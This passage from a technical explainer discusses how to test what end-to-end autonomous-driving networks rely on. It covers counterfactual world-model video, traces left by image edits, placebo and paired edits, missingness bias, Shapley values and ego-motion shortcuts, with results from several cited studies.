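| BirdDreams | Ego trajectory, starting positions and directions of vehicles | Front camera video and a map from above |

HelloWorld keeps the ego vehicle's motion separate from the map and boxes. In many earlier models, the tester supplies the boxes as they would appear from the moving camera, so the boxes also reflect the ego vehicle's motion. HelloWorld can run with either control switched off because its training included such cases.

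Wayve's later models are aimed more directly at testing. The trade publication ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reports that GAIA-3 can generate dangerous "what-if" scenarios and that, in early studies, simulated tests closely matched real driving results. Seo and colleagues report that GAIA-4, which Wayve presented in August 2026, can let selected road users react to the ego vehicle while the rest of the scene follows the recording.

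A simulator could match real driving results overall and still get individual cases wrong, for example by producing the correct number of collisions but putting them in the wrong scenes. Waymo wants to use its model to judge individual cases, such as whether its car could safely have driven on instead of yielding. Its announcement includes selected videos of new routes but doesn't report how often the model preserves what happened in the recorded drive.

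### Two predictions from the same moment

Zhang and colleagues use two formulas to explain why a new action alone isn't enough to determine what would have happened. Their example is a red car that emerges from a side street.

Let H be the history, meaning the part of the recording before the action changes, and let F⁺ be what the camera recorded afterwards. The new action is a′. The state of the world, w, includes things that the history doesn't reveal, such as a car waiting out of sight. For a video Y, the usual method computes

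p(Y | H, a′) = Σ_w p(Y | w, a′) · p(w | H)

Zhang and colleagues call this the direct prediction. The counterfactual prediction is

p(Y_a′ | H, F⁺) = Σ_w p(Y | w, a′) · p(w | H, F⁺)

Both formulas average the predictions of what would follow from each possible state of the world, weighted by how likely that state is. They differ only in the weights, which are based on the history alone in the direct prediction and also on what happened later in the counterfactual.

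Suppose a car is about to emerge in 10% of the situations that look like this one. Perfect direct prediction would then include a car in 10% of the generated videos. But the recording shows that a car did emerge, so the counterfactual should include it every time. Better image quality or more training wouldn't remove this difference, because the model's input doesn't include whether a car is about to emerge.

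The training data can cause a second error. Human drivers often accelerate because they see that the road is clear. A model trained on their drives can learn to associate acceleration with a clear road, so it may leave out a car when given an acceleration to simulate. PlanT made a similar error by relying on the ego vehicle's angle as a sign that it was safe to pull out. The direct prediction gives the effect of imposing the action (Pearl's second level) only if the recorded actions contain no information about the world beyond what is in the history.

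### Abduction, action and prediction

The standard method for computing a counterfactual has three steps. The first, abduction, infers the state of the world from everything in the recording. The second, action, replaces what the ego vehicle did. The third, prediction, computes what follows in that same world.

Zhang and colleagues built a simple version that needs no extra training:

1. A depth model estimates how far away each pixel in the later recording is, and the program turns the pixels into coloured points in 3D.
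2. The program moves the camera to the new trajectory and projects the points into its view. The red car now appears where the new camera would have recorded it.
3. The world model fills in the areas that the recorded points don't cover.
4. The program puts the projected pixels back wherever the world model has blurred them, and smooths the edges.

This method assumes that the other road users would have moved as they did in the recording. The researchers therefore study only the first second or so after the action changes, which leaves other drivers little time to react. Over a longer period, the assumption can fail. For example, a pedestrian who would have stopped if the ego vehicle had slowed down would keep walking in the generated video.

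### A test with known answers

Zhang and colleagues created 186 cases in the CARLA simulator and ran each one three times:

- In the factual run, the ego vehicle follows its original trajectory and an event occurs, such as a car emerging from a side street.
- In the counterfactual run, the same event occurs but the ego vehicle accelerates, slows down or stops. This run, P, is the correct answer.
- In the run without the event, U, the ego vehicle takes the new action but the other car keeps waiting.

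Each run has 1.5 seconds of shared history and one second to predict. An image encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers, measures the similarity s between two videos frame by frame. For a prediction Ŷ, the researchers calculate

Δ(Ŷ) = s(Ŷ, P) − s(Ŷ, U)

and then the recovered fraction

Rec(Ŷ) = [Δ(Ŷ) − Δ(U)] / [Δ(P) − Δ(U)]

A recovered fraction of 1 means the prediction matches the video with the event (P), and 0 means it matches the video without it (U). Suppose the similarity between P and U is 0.90, so Δ(P) is 0.10 and Δ(U) is −0.10. A prediction with a similarity of 0.93 to P and 0.95 to U is closer to the video without the event. Its Δ is −0.02, and its recovered fraction is 0.08 / 0.20 = 0.4.

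The researchers tested two public world models, Vista and DrivingWorld. The table gives the recovered fraction with DINOv2, one of two image encoders they used.

| Event | Cases | Vista, direct | Vista, with later recording | DrivingWorld, direct | DrivingWorld, with later recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car emerges from side street | 60 | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| Vehicle ahead cuts in | 45 | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
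| Vehicle ahead brakes | 81 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| All | 186 | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.31 | 0.67 |

With the other encoder, CLIP, the overall scores rose from 0.33 to 0.65 for Vista and from 0.24 to 0.64 for DrivingWorld. Braking is the least informative event, because a lead vehicle also looks larger when the ego vehicle accelerates towards it.

Most of the improvement came from moving the recorded pixels. Without the last two steps, the method scored 0.68 with Vista and 0.67 with DrivingWorld. Those steps made the images look better but recovered almost nothing more of the event. The method used geometry to reproduce what the cameras had recorded, and the world model mainly to fill the gaps.

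The researchers also supplied pixels from the wrong moment or the wrong drive. The recovered fraction was only about 0.40 with pixels from half a second earlier. With pixels from a similar event in another drive, it was 0.62 and 0.64, almost as high as with the correct pixels (0.66 and 0.67). The recovered fraction can therefore show that a video contains the right kind of event, but not that it contains the right car on the right street. A region-by-region comparison of the images did detect the error, with the distance from the correct video rising from 0.225 to 0.564 for Vista and from 0.261 to 0.556 for DrivingWorld.

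Both world models date from 2024 and were trained mainly on other kinds of images, so newer models might score higher on CARLA. But even a much better model could not determine whether the red car was coming without the later recording.

### Choosing which road user to change

Researchers can also use world models to answer questions about other drivers. *CounterScene* (Jing, Hao and colleagues, 2026) starts with a recorded scene that ended safely and simulates what would have happened if one road user hadn't waited or kept their distance. Its world model generates paths on an overhead map instead of video.

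The program first chooses the road user whose behaviour seems to be preventing a collision. For two vehicles whose paths cross, the danger score is

s = v_rel / (Δt + 0.5)

where v_rel is their relative speed in metres per second and Δt is the estimated difference in seconds between their arrival times at the crossing point. A van with a relative speed of 10 m/s that would arrive 1.5 seconds after the ego vehicle scores 5. A car at 12 m/s that would arrive 3.5 seconds after it scores 3, so the program chooses the van. For vehicles in the same lane, the score is the closing speed divided by the smallest distance between them.

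The model generates paths by gradually removing noise from random ones. While the model does this, the program pulls the van towards the crossing point and shrinks the difference in arrival times. The program directly changes only the van's path, and the model predicts how everyone else responds.

Jing and colleagues call this selection causal, but the score depends only on speeds, distances and arrival times. The program doesn't change each road user in turn to find out which one makes the difference. The researchers tested the selection rule by trying other ways of choosing road users while keeping the rest of the system the same.

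| How the program chooses | Collisions | Average distance from recorded paths |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 10.0% | 1.024 m |
| By time to collision | 8.0% | 1.036 m |
| By distance | 9.5% | 1.004 m |
| CounterScene's rule | 11.0% | 0.721 m |

The rule produced barely more collisions than a random choice, but it changed the paths much less. The researchers treat a small distance from the recording as a sign of realism. A small distance is better evidence that the intervention was small, because a van that fails to yield must leave its recorded path, and even a small departure can be implausible.

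In the main test, Jing and colleagues generated up to ten seconds of traffic from 100 nuScenes scenes and counted collisions, hard braking and vehicles leaving the road. Over ten seconds, CounterScene caused collisions in 22.7% of cases. The paper's headline comparison is with CCDiff, at 12.3%, but another method, STRIVE, reached 15.3%.

These percentages measure how well each method finds dangerous possibilities, not how likely a crash would have been. For every method, the researchers generated 16 versions of each scene and kept the most dangerous one. If each version had an independent 2% chance of a collision, about 28% of scenes would have a collision in at least one version. The results are useful for building stress tests but not for measuring what a driving network relies on.

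### A changed action and a changed object

Working out what would have happened after a different action requires a correct account of that particular drive, while testing whether a driving network relies on an object requires only two inputs that differ in that object alone.

A world model that leaves out the red car therefore fails at the first task, but its video may still be usable for the second. If the car is missing from both versions, the tester can find out whether the network relies on a pedestrian in the same scene, although the result applies to the generated scene and not to the recorded one.

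Before trusting a world model's prediction for a changed action, the tester can run the model with the action the ego vehicle actually took. If the red car doesn't appear in that run, its absence after a different action is not evidence of what that action would have caused.

Changing an object raises a different problem, because a world model often regenerates the whole video. *RISE* (Lu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) made training clips of traffic incidents by giving a video generator one image from a recorded drive and a description of an incident, with instructions to keep the road, the background and the initial traffic the same. But the researchers had to estimate the ego vehicle's motion from the finished clip, so they didn't control even that. They removed badly distorted clips by hand. Such clips may be good enough for training, but if a network plans differently on a clip than on its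 source, many things besides the incident could be the cause.

In *TrafficImag*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often video generators make unwanted changes. They removed or inserted one road user in images from fixed roadside cameras and had three general-purpose generators continue each scene for eight seconds. Seedance 2.0 kept the other road users and the background consistent in 81.7% of videos, Sora 2 Pro in 73.3% and Veo 3.1 in 63.3%. In some failed videos, a removed vehicle came back or extra vehicles appeared. Models built for driving may do better, but their output can also vary between runs. When Seo and colleagues changed only the random seed in BirdDreams, one video ended in a collision and the other didn't.

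### Pairing generated videos

A tester can reduce these problems by comparing generated videos with one another instead of comparing a generated video with the recording. To test whether a network relies on a pedestrian, the tester would generate three versions:

1. The original scene, with the pedestrian.
2. The same scene without the pedestrian.
3. The original scene without a harmless object of similar size, such as a bin beside the road.

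All three should use the same ego motion, map, boxes and random seed. The tester then records the network's plan at the same moment in each and repeats the procedure with other seeds.

Suppose the network plans to cover 16 m on average in the original scene, 29 m without the pedestrian and 18 m without the bin. Removing the pedestrian lengthens the plan by 13 m, but removing the bin lengthens it by only 2 m, so about 11 m is specific to the pedestrian. If removing the bin had lengthened the plan by 12 m, most of the 13 m would have come from something other than the pedestrian, such as visual traces of the editing.

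Fixed boxes are an advantage here, although they make a world model less realistic as a simulator. With fixed boxes, a van waiting for the pedestrian stays in place when the pedestrian is removed, whereas in a reactive model it might drive off.

The rest of the video can change even when the seed stays the same. Someone who hasn't seen the network's plans should therefore check every set of videos and discard those in which other road users have changed. Li and colleagues found that both videos met all their requirements in 80% of 45 pairs. At that rate, a tester who wants 16 usable pairs would need to generate about 20, and more for sets of three.

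## How can a response to the missing object be told from a response to the edit?

The most direct test is to run the network on another edited image that has similar traces of editing but still contains the object. If the plan changes only when the object is missing, the traces are probably not the cause. Detectors and human raters can help check an edit, but they don't show how the driving network responds to the traces.

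### Two changes in one edit

When a tester erases a pedestrian from a photograph, an editing program fills in the patch where the pedestrian was. The network may respond to the missing pedestrian or to the filled-in patch.

Let X(p, e) be the distance that the network plans to cover, where p is 1 if the pedestrian is in the image and e is 1 if the image contains traces of editing. The tester compares the original, X(1, 0), with the edited image, X(0, 1). The difference has two parts:

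X(0, 1) − X(1, 0) = [X(0, 0) − X(1, 0)] + [X(0, 1) − X(0, 0)]

The first bracket is the effect of the pedestrian and the second is the effect of the traces. The tester can't compute them separately, because X(0, 0) requires a real photograph of the same street without the pedestrian.

Suppose a network plans to cover 16 m with a pedestrian in view and would plan to cover 32 m on the real empty street. If removing the pedestrian from the image leaves a dark smudge, the network may brake for the smudge and plan to cover only 18 m. The tester would then measure a 2 m difference and conclude that the network barely responds to pedestrians, when the true effect is 16 m. Traces of the edit can also create a false response. A network that ignores pedestrians might plan to cover 32 m in the original image but only 25 m in the edited one because of the smudge, and the tester would attribute the 7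 m difference to the pedestrian.

### What an edit leaves behind

| Trace | Driving example | How the network might respond |
|---|---|---|
| Black mask | A black rectangle covers the car ahead | Treats the rectangle as an obstacle |
| Blurred fill | The road behind an erased van has no lane markings | Loses track of the lane |
| Shadow, reflection or glare | Red tail-light glare stays on a wet road after the car is gone | Still brakes for a car |
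| Flicker | The filled patch changes from frame to frame | Treats the patch as something moving |
| Disagreement between sensors | A cyclist is missing from the front camera but not from the side camera or lidar | Still responds to the cyclist |
| Changes elsewhere | The editor slightly redraws a distant traffic light | Responds to the light |
| Wrong lighting or ground contact | An inserted car is too bright for dusk or floats above the road | Doesn't treat it as a normal car |

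In the Check-Up, Yang and colleagues extended each pedestrian's mask by 9 pixels before filling it in. This covers the blurred edge of the body, but a long shadow can reach much farther. Deleting the pedestrian's lidar points also leaves a gap, because the laser never measured the ground hidden behind the pedestrian.

Video makes consistent editing much harder. Manalu and colleagues needed 1,332 masks to erase 157 objects named in Alpamayo-1.5's written reasoning, about eight masks per object. They tracked each object through the frames of every camera that showed it and corrected the masks by hand. They then discarded scenes in which evidence of the object remained, such as tail-light glare. Discarding these scenes makes the remaining edits more reliable, but it may also bias the sample towards scenes with objects that are easy to erase.

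An inserted car can have the wrong lighting. According to *DecoupleGS*, a 3D reconstruction often stores a car's colours together with the light that fell on it during the recording, so a car from a sunny street still looks sunlit when a tester moves it to a dark one. *DecoupleGS* estimates the local light from the surrounding scene, adjusts the car's colours to match and adds a shadow that is fainter under an overcast sky.

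Some editors also change the image outside the region they were meant to edit. For *TrafficImag*, Li and colleagues measured this change with LPIPS, a score of visual difference that is 0 for identical images. The four editors they tested scored between 0.052 and 0.081. A tester can avoid these changes by copying only the edited region back into the original photograph, as long as that region includes the object's shadow and reflections.

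### Masks in image classification

Researchers first studied this problem in image classifiers. To check whether a saliency map had found the important pixels, they commonly replaced the pixels it highlighted with a plain colour and measured how far accuracy fell. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) pointed out that accuracy might fall only because the network had not been trained on such images.

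One experiment replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image in ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. The network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a new network trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. So most of the useful information was still in the images, but the original network couldn't use it.

The ROAR method (remove and retrain) trains a new network after each removal of pixels. If accuracy falls further than it does after random removal, the pixels that the saliency map ranked highest are informative. Several popular saliency methods did no better than a random ranking on this test.

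ROAR can't show what a released driving network relies on, because the retrained network may rely on different things. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that the retrained network can also learn from the positions of the missing pixels. In driving data, a mask in the shape of a pedestrian would still show where the pedestrian was.

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) showed that masking causes systematic errors as well as lower accuracy. When they blacked out small squares of ImageNet photographs, ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, increasingly classified the images as "maze", "crossword puzzle" or "carton". These labels fit the pattern of black squares better than the rest of the photograph. The predictions changed quickly even when the researchers masked the least relevant regions first.

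This bias also affected explanations from LIME, which scores image regions by masking them in different combinations. The explanations depended heavily on the colour of the mask. Across eight mask colours, LIME's explanations for ResNet-50 agreed with one another barely more than random explanations did.

Jain and colleagues largely avoided the problem with a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and represents each as a token. They deleted the tokens for the masked region, so the network received no black pixels. But deleting the tokens for a car ahead only withholds information about that part of the street, whereas a real empty road would give the network evidence that the lane is clear.

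More recent work still finds this bias. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, describe a vision transformer that correctly detects a brain tumour in a scan but answers "healthy" when black patches cover irrelevant parts of it. They correct the bias by adjusting only the classifier's outputs:

R(z) = Wz + b

Here z is the list of scores the classifier gives to the possible answers. The program fits W and b so that the corrected answers for masked images match the original answers for unmasked ones.

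In a driving network, if the training masks covered pedestrians who affected the plan, the correction would learn to restore the original plan and hide the effect the tester wants to measure. The tester could instead fit the correction on masks over empty road, but it might not transfer to masks over people.

### The same planner with different-looking cars

*RECAST* shows how much a car's appearance can affect a closed-loop test. The researchers rebuilt nine drives from Waymo's public dataset and removed all moving traffic except one vehicle. This vehicle cut in, approached from the opposite direction or stood still facing the ego vehicle. Each of these three behaviours was run with two settings for distance and motion, for a total of 54 runs per version of the vehicle.

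The planner was always GTRS-Dense, which receives rendered camera images and the ego vehicle's state. The target vehicle's starting state, movement rules and collision box also stayed the same, but different methods produced the images. Street Gaussians and OmniRe build a car from the recorded views alone, so its unrecorded sides can look broken when it turns. TRELLIS, Asset Harvester and *RECAST* generate a complete car.

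| Background | Car | Runs without a collision | Average minimum predicted time to collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street Gaussians | Street Gaussians | 22.2% | 0.80 s |
| Street Gaussians | TRELLIS | 61.1% | 2.12 s |
| Street Gaussians | Asset Harvester | 55.6% | 2.07 s |
| Street Gaussians | *RECAST* | 63.0% | 2.15 s |
| OmniRe | OmniRe | 35.2% | 1.18 s |
| OmniRe | TRELLIS | 59.3% | 2.14 s |
| OmniRe | Asset Harvester | 61.1% | 2.12 s |

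The difference between the Street Gaussians and *RECAST* cars is 40.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 25.9 to 55.6). The runs were deterministic, so random variation between repeats can't explain this gap. The differences among the complete cars are much smaller. *RECAST*'s lead over TRELLIS on the same background comes from a single run.

A tester who used only the Street Gaussians cars might have blamed the planner for dozens of crashes that depended on the rendering. In closed loop, the effects of a distorted image can also build up during the run. The study has no matching runs with real images, so the rate for real cars may not be 63.0%. A complete car is more realistic, but the planner may respond to some other property of the generated cars.

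This result also makes other reconstruction-based stress tests harder to interpret. In NeuroNCAP, poor rendering might have contributed to some collisions. It probably doesn't explain most of the crashes into stationary vehicles, because a simple braking rule avoided over 90% of them using detections from the same rendered images.

### Real and rendered streets

Even an unedited reconstruction can change a network's plans. *DecoupleGS* compares the planner UniAD's open-loop results on real images with its results on images from four renderers.

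| Images | Planning error | Minimum time to collision |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.76 m | 3.5 s |
| *DecoupleGS* | 0.82 m | 3.3 s |
| HUGSIM | 0.94 m | 2.8 s |
| OASim | 1.02 m | 2.9 s |
| RealEngine | 1.15 m | 2.4 s |

The error was 24% higher with HUGSIM's images than with real ones, so part of a planner's difficulty in HUGSIM may come from the rendering. The averages could also understate how much individual plans changed, because a plan can change without getting further from the reference path.

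*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the second version of NAVSIM, reports a similar comparison with LTF, a planner trained on real images. On images made by Gaussian splatting, LTF's perception results changed little, but its planning score fell more. Cao and colleagues attribute this to the planner's sensitivity to unfamiliar inputs. An image can therefore be good enough for detecting cars and still affect the plan.

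As with generated videos, comparing renderings of a street with and without the car largely cancels out the effect of the artificial background. However, the patch of road where the car was may still look wrong.

Another option is to avoid images altogether. *FlowSim* (Wu, 2026) predicts the driving network's internal representation from an earlier one and a description of the new scene. This avoids rendering errors, but the predicted representation can contain its own errors, and the planning layers may respond to those.

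### Checking that the object is gone

Yang and colleagues ran a separate object detector, Faster R-CNN, on their images. It found the target pedestrian in 100% of the originals, 8.5% of the images with the pedestrian erased and 89.9% of the darkened ones, so most removals worked and darkening usually left the pedestrian recognisable.

Failed removals make a network seem less responsive, because the pedestrian is still visible in both images. Across the models, erasing the pedestrian had 0.23–0.47 times the effect of darkening the image. This rose to 0.30–0.64 times when the researchers kept only edits that passed the detector's check. Darkening still moved every model's plan further than erasing the pedestrian did.

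A detector can't show that an edit does nothing besides remove the object. It may find no pedestrian in a smudge that still makes the driving network brake. Yang and colleagues counted a pedestrian as found only if the detector's confidence was at least 0.5 and its box overlapped the correct one enough. A driving network might respond to evidence too weak to meet those thresholds.

### Why looking real to people is not enough

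Manalu and colleagues asked five people to rate three removal tools from 1 to 5: RORem and ObjectClear, which edit single images, and DiffuEraser, which edits video. The raters first judged the edited image alone, then compared it with the original.

| Question | DiffuEraser | RORem | ObjectClear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the edited image look real? | 3.19 | 3.40 | 4.45 |
| Is the object gone and the background convincing? | 3.24 | 3.65 | 4.64 |
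| Are its shadows, reflections and glare gone? | 3.21 | 3.44 | 4.67 |
| Is the rest of the image unchanged? | 3.96 | 4.12 | 4.70 |
| Average | 3.40 | 3.65 | 4.61 |

ObjectClear did best on every question, and its lead over RORem was largest for shadows, reflections and glare, which it can remove by editing beyond the mask. No question covered whether the fill stayed steady over time, and it may not, because ObjectClear edits each frame separately.

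These ratings are a good reason to choose ObjectClear over the other two tools, but they don't show that a driving network is unaffected by the traces it leaves. People look for odd shapes and missing shadows, whereas a network processes the value of every pixel. A convincing patch of road may lack the camera's fine noise, and changes too faint for people to notice can flip a classifier's decision. Sridhar and colleagues also warn that realistic fills can introduce artifacts. It's also possible that a patch people find ugly might have no effect on a network.

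Panda and colleagues argue that their realistic edits let them attribute a change in the plan to the object rather than to rendering artifacts. They report no placebo edit to test this, so the size of the edits may partly explain why erasing larger objects tended to move the plan further.

They also compared the model's internal features at the position of each erased object before and after the edit, and reported that the filled region was more self-consistent than the original. This is weak evidence that the edits were harmless. Their measure, one minus the cosine similarity of the features, can't be negative, yet the reported values are negative and around 0.0000001 in size, so they are probably rounding errors. It would also be surprising if erasing a bus left these features almost unchanged, so the measurement itself may have gone wrong.

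### Placebo edits

A placebo edit uses the same tool on a part of the scene where it changes nothing important. Yang and colleagues pasted inpainted patches onto empty road and found that the patches had 5% to 17% of the effect of removing the pedestrian. If removing the pedestrian moved a plan by 0.5 m, a patch would typically move it by about 3 to 9 cm. It is therefore unlikely that traces of the editing caused most of the measured response, or that they hid a strong response to pedestrians.

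The true effect of the traces could still be somewhat larger, because plain road is easier to fill in convincingly than the area behind a pedestrian, which may contain a kerb, a crossing and parts of other people. A better placebo would match the pedestrian's size and distance and have an equally complicated background.

Comparing the plans for the two edited images directly is also better than subtracting the size of one displacement from the other. If erasing the pedestrian lengthens the plan by 3 m and the placebo shortens it by 1 m, subtracting the sizes gives 2 m, but the two plans differ by 4 m. The 4 m difference is the better estimate of the pedestrian's effect because both images contain traces of editing.

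This estimate assumes that the traces have the same effect with and without the pedestrian. If the car is already stopping for the pedestrian, a smudge can hardly make it brake more, so the placebo would seem to have little effect. The tester should therefore also put pedestrian-shaped patches into photographs of streets that really are empty. This measures the second bracket in the formula directly, although on different streets.

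### Trying other editors and putting the object back

If several editors erase the same pedestrian and the plan changes the same way each time, the cause is unlikely to be an artifact of one editor. The editors may still share a flaw, such as overly smooth fills. Panda and colleagues have a second editing system built from LaMa and FLUX Fill, but they don't report whether it gives the same results.

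The tester first has to check that each image editor made the intended change. In the roadside images that Li and colleagues used, the four editors successfully removed a road user in 75.0% to 90.0% of cases and inserted one in 58.3% to 76.7%. Insertion is harder because the new road user must have the right size, direction, lighting and contact with the ground. If results differ between editors, the reason may therefore be only that one of them failed to make the edit.

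The tester can also erase an object and then put it back. Pasting in the original pixels would recreate the original photograph, so the editor has to generate or render the object again. Suppose the network plans to cover 16 m in the original image, 30 m without the pedestrian and 17 m after the editor puts the pedestrian back. The plan has almost returned to its original length even though the image still contains traces of the editing, so the missing pedestrian probably caused most of the change. If the last plan were 29 m long, either the traces caused the change or the network didn't recognise the new pedestrian. A pedestrian detector could help distinguish these explanations.

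### Recording the same street twice

Recording the real scene with and without the object avoids editing traces. Yang and colleagues intend to do this with their own vehicle. But two drives are never identical. The clouds move, other traffic changes, and the car may pass half a metre further to the left. The tester should therefore record the empty street at least twice and measure how far the network's plan shifts between those recordings.

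Paired recordings can also test the editor. The tester erases the pedestrian from the first recording and compares the resulting plan with the plan for the real empty street. If these plans differ no more than the plans for two real recordings of the empty street do, the traces of the edit have no measurable effect on the plan for that street. Repeating this on a few dozen streets would show how far testers can trust the same editor when they have no matching recording of the empty street.

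## When does a perfect edit still mislead?

Even when an edit removes an object without a trace, the comparison can mislead if something else in the input is enough to produce the same plan. The remaining scene may make no sense without the object, and a result from one street may not hold on another. These problems come from the design of the test, so a better image editor can't solve them.

### Two reasons to stop

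If a network stops for either a red light or a stopped car, and both are present, removing only one doesn't change its plan. Philosophers call this overdetermination, where an effect has several causes and each would have been enough. The "but-for" test used in law, by which A caused B if B would not have happened without A, fails in such cases. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gives the example of a forest that burns down after lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match. Under Halpern's two earlier definitions, written with Judea Pearl, the lightning is a cause because, in an imagined case without the match, the forest burns only if lightning strikes. Under the newer definition, other facts can be held fixed only as they actually were, so the lightning and the match together are the cause, and each is part of it. Under either approach,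 the tester needs a run with both the red light and the stopped car removed.

In preemption, one cause acts first and prevents another from acting. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock breaks it just before Billy's would have. Halpern identifies Suzy's throw as the cause by holding fixed that Billy's rock never hit the bottle. Under that condition, the bottle would survive if Suzy didn't throw.

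A line of stopped cars can mislead in a similar way. If the network plans to stop behind the nearer of two cars, erasing the farther one changes nothing, and erasing the nearer one only moves the stopping point about 6 m further on. If the test only checks whether the network still plans to stop, erasing either car doesn't change the result. This may partly explain why Lusvarghi and Gozalvez, who ran removal tests on more than 80,000 simulated scenes, never found more than one relevant object in a scene on a straight road with one lane per direction.

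Two slow cars side by side are easier to test. In another scene, each car blocks one lane, and the ego vehicle has to slow down. Both cars count as relevant because removing either one opens a lane.

### Removing objects together

To find causes that hide one another, the tester has to remove objects in combination. Suppose a lead car is waiting at a red light, and the network would plan these distances:

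| What is present | Planned distance | Reduction from the empty road |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 32 m | 0 m |
| Red light only | 22 m | 10 m |
| Lead car only | 16 m | 16 m |
| Both | 16 m | 16 m |

Removing only the light from the full scene has no effect, and removing only the car adds 6 m. These two effects leave 10 m of the total reduction unexplained.

Shapley values divide the whole 16 m between the two. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 as a way to share a team's winnings among its members. The tester adds the objects to an empty road in every possible order and averages the change that each object makes:

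φ_i = average over all orders of [v(objects before i, plus i) − v(objects before i)]

Here v is the reduction in planned distance. If the light comes first, it shortens the plan by 10 m and the car shortens it by another 6 m. If the car comes first, it shortens the plan by 16 m and the light adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives the light a value of (10 + 0) / 2 = 5 m and the car a value of (6 + 16) / 2 = 11 m.

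Shapley values can't show which rule the network follows. They assign each of two objects 8 m of a 16 m reduction whether the network stops for either object or only when both are present. The tester should also publish the four distances, one for each combination of the objects. The calculation also uses nearly empty roads, where the network may behave unusually.

The number of combinations doubles with each added object, reaching 1,048,576 for 20 objects. Testing them all would take almost two days per scene at 0.15 seconds per run, the time *DROID* needed for each removal. A tester can instead remove the objects one at a time in 100 random orders, which takes about 1,900 runs, or five minutes. If an object's contribution has a standard deviation of 5 m across orders, its estimated average contribution has a standard error of 0.5 m. Testing every pair takes only 190 runs but misses the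 effects of larger groups. For camera images, each combination also needs its own edited image.

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) discusses the same problem for tests that switch off parts of a neural network. Some language models have backup components that take over when researchers disable the main one. Mueller suggests searching step by step for groups that matter and adding things as well as removing them. The Autoware tests, for example, added road users to an empty road one at a time. Removing and adding each of 20 objects takes only about 40 runs.

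Even testing both removal and addition can fail to reveal what a network relies on. Suppose a network brakes when at least two people are standing near the kerb. Removing one person from a group of three leaves two, and adding one to an empty street gives only one, so neither edit changes the network's decision. Guo and colleagues leave a test for reliance spread across many objects to future work.

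Mueller also points out that causes inside neural networks often add up, so each one still has a measurable effect. Causes are less likely to add up in a driving decision such as stopping, because a second reason to stop changes nothing when the first is already enough.

### A car that is already braking

The ego vehicle's motion can also be enough for the network to plan a stop. Suppose the vehicle has slowed from 12 to 8 m/s over the past two seconds because the human driver saw a pedestrian. The network plans to stop after 16 m with the pedestrian in the images and after 18 m without. The network may just be continuing the driver's braking, which would make the pedestrian seem to matter little.

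*Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* gave early evidence that a car's recorded motion can dominate the plan. It tested VAD on nuScenes and found an average distance error of 0.37 m with normal inputs and only 0.46 m with blank cameras, but 6.16 m with the speed input set to zero. The cameras still helped somewhat, since blanking them raised the collision rate from 0.33% to 0.54%. Even an ideal planner would show some of the extra error at zero speed, because a car starting from rest can't immediately match a driver who is already moving.

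AdaptiveAD, the planner introduced in *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status*, is designed to reduce this dependence. One branch processes the scene without the ego vehicle's motion, another uses that motion, and a third component combines their plans. The researchers changed the speed input of AdaptiveAD and of their own version of VAD.

| Speed input | VAD, average error | AdaptiveAD, average error |
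|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.61 m | 0.47 m |
| Half the correct speed | 3.05 m | 2.41 m |
| Zero | 5.54 m | 4.08 m |
| 100 m/s | 14.93 m | 5.06 m |

AdaptiveAD has smaller errors throughout, but setting the speed to zero still multiplies its error by almost nine. Its advantage is clearest at 100 m/s, a speed that no car in the data would reach. In closed-loop testing, setting the speed to zero lowered VAD's driving score from 44.35 to 14.63 and AdaptiveAD's from 49.47 to 19.91.

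Newer benchmarks haven't fully removed the problem. In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) replaced a planner's camera input with stored features from earlier drives at the same place. The planner could know the road layout but not the current traffic or the colour of the lights. After retraining on these memories, it scored 91.1 on the first version of NAVSIM, compared with 93.7 for the original camera-based planner and 72.9 for a version with neither cameras nor memories.

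In most of the examined scenes where the memory-based planner stopped at a red light or crossing, the input already showed that the car was braking, and the memory of the crossing helped the planner continue braking. This shows that a planner can score well on NAVSIM without perceiving current traffic. We can't conclude that the camera-based planner ignores traffic, because the two planners were trained differently.

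On Bench2Drive, where every route starts from a standstill, the memory-based planner scored 34.7 and the camera-based one scored 61.0. In a closed-loop test, the network's own motion soon replaces the human driver's recorded motion, but the network can then continue its own braking.

In an open-loop test, the tester can replace the braking history with a steady 8 m/s and erase the pedestrian again. If the network now plans to cover 17 m with the pedestrian and 32 m without, it relies on the pedestrian, and the braking history was hiding this. If the distances are 31 m and 32 m, the network was mostly continuing the earlier braking.

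This doubles the number of runs per scene from two to four. It also creates a mismatch with the video, because the braking car covered 20 m in the past two seconds but covers only 16 m in the new history. For a network that uses only 0.4 seconds of video, the mismatch is 16 cm. It would be much larger in the replays by Yang and colleagues, which often combine a moving car's speed with images from a stationary one. Choosing moments before the human driver reacts avoids the mismatch, but fewer scenes qualify and the pedestrian is farther away in them.

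### Traffic that waits for nothing

Suppose the ego vehicle is approaching a car that has stopped behind a broken-down van blocking the lane. The network plans to stop after 16 m. Erasing the van leaves the car waiting in front of an open road, and the plan doesn't change. If the van had never been there, the car would have driven on and the network might have planned to cover 32 m. The van's direct effect on the plan is zero, but its total effect, which includes making the car stop, is 16 m.

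A frozen scene can also give the network a misleading clue. Suppose a bus in the next lane has stopped for a pedestrian on a crossing. When the tester erases the pedestrian, the network extends its plan only from 16 m to 20 m, because a bus stopped at a crossing often means that someone is hidden behind it. The small change could reflect careful driving, but a tester might conclude that the network barely responds to pedestrians.

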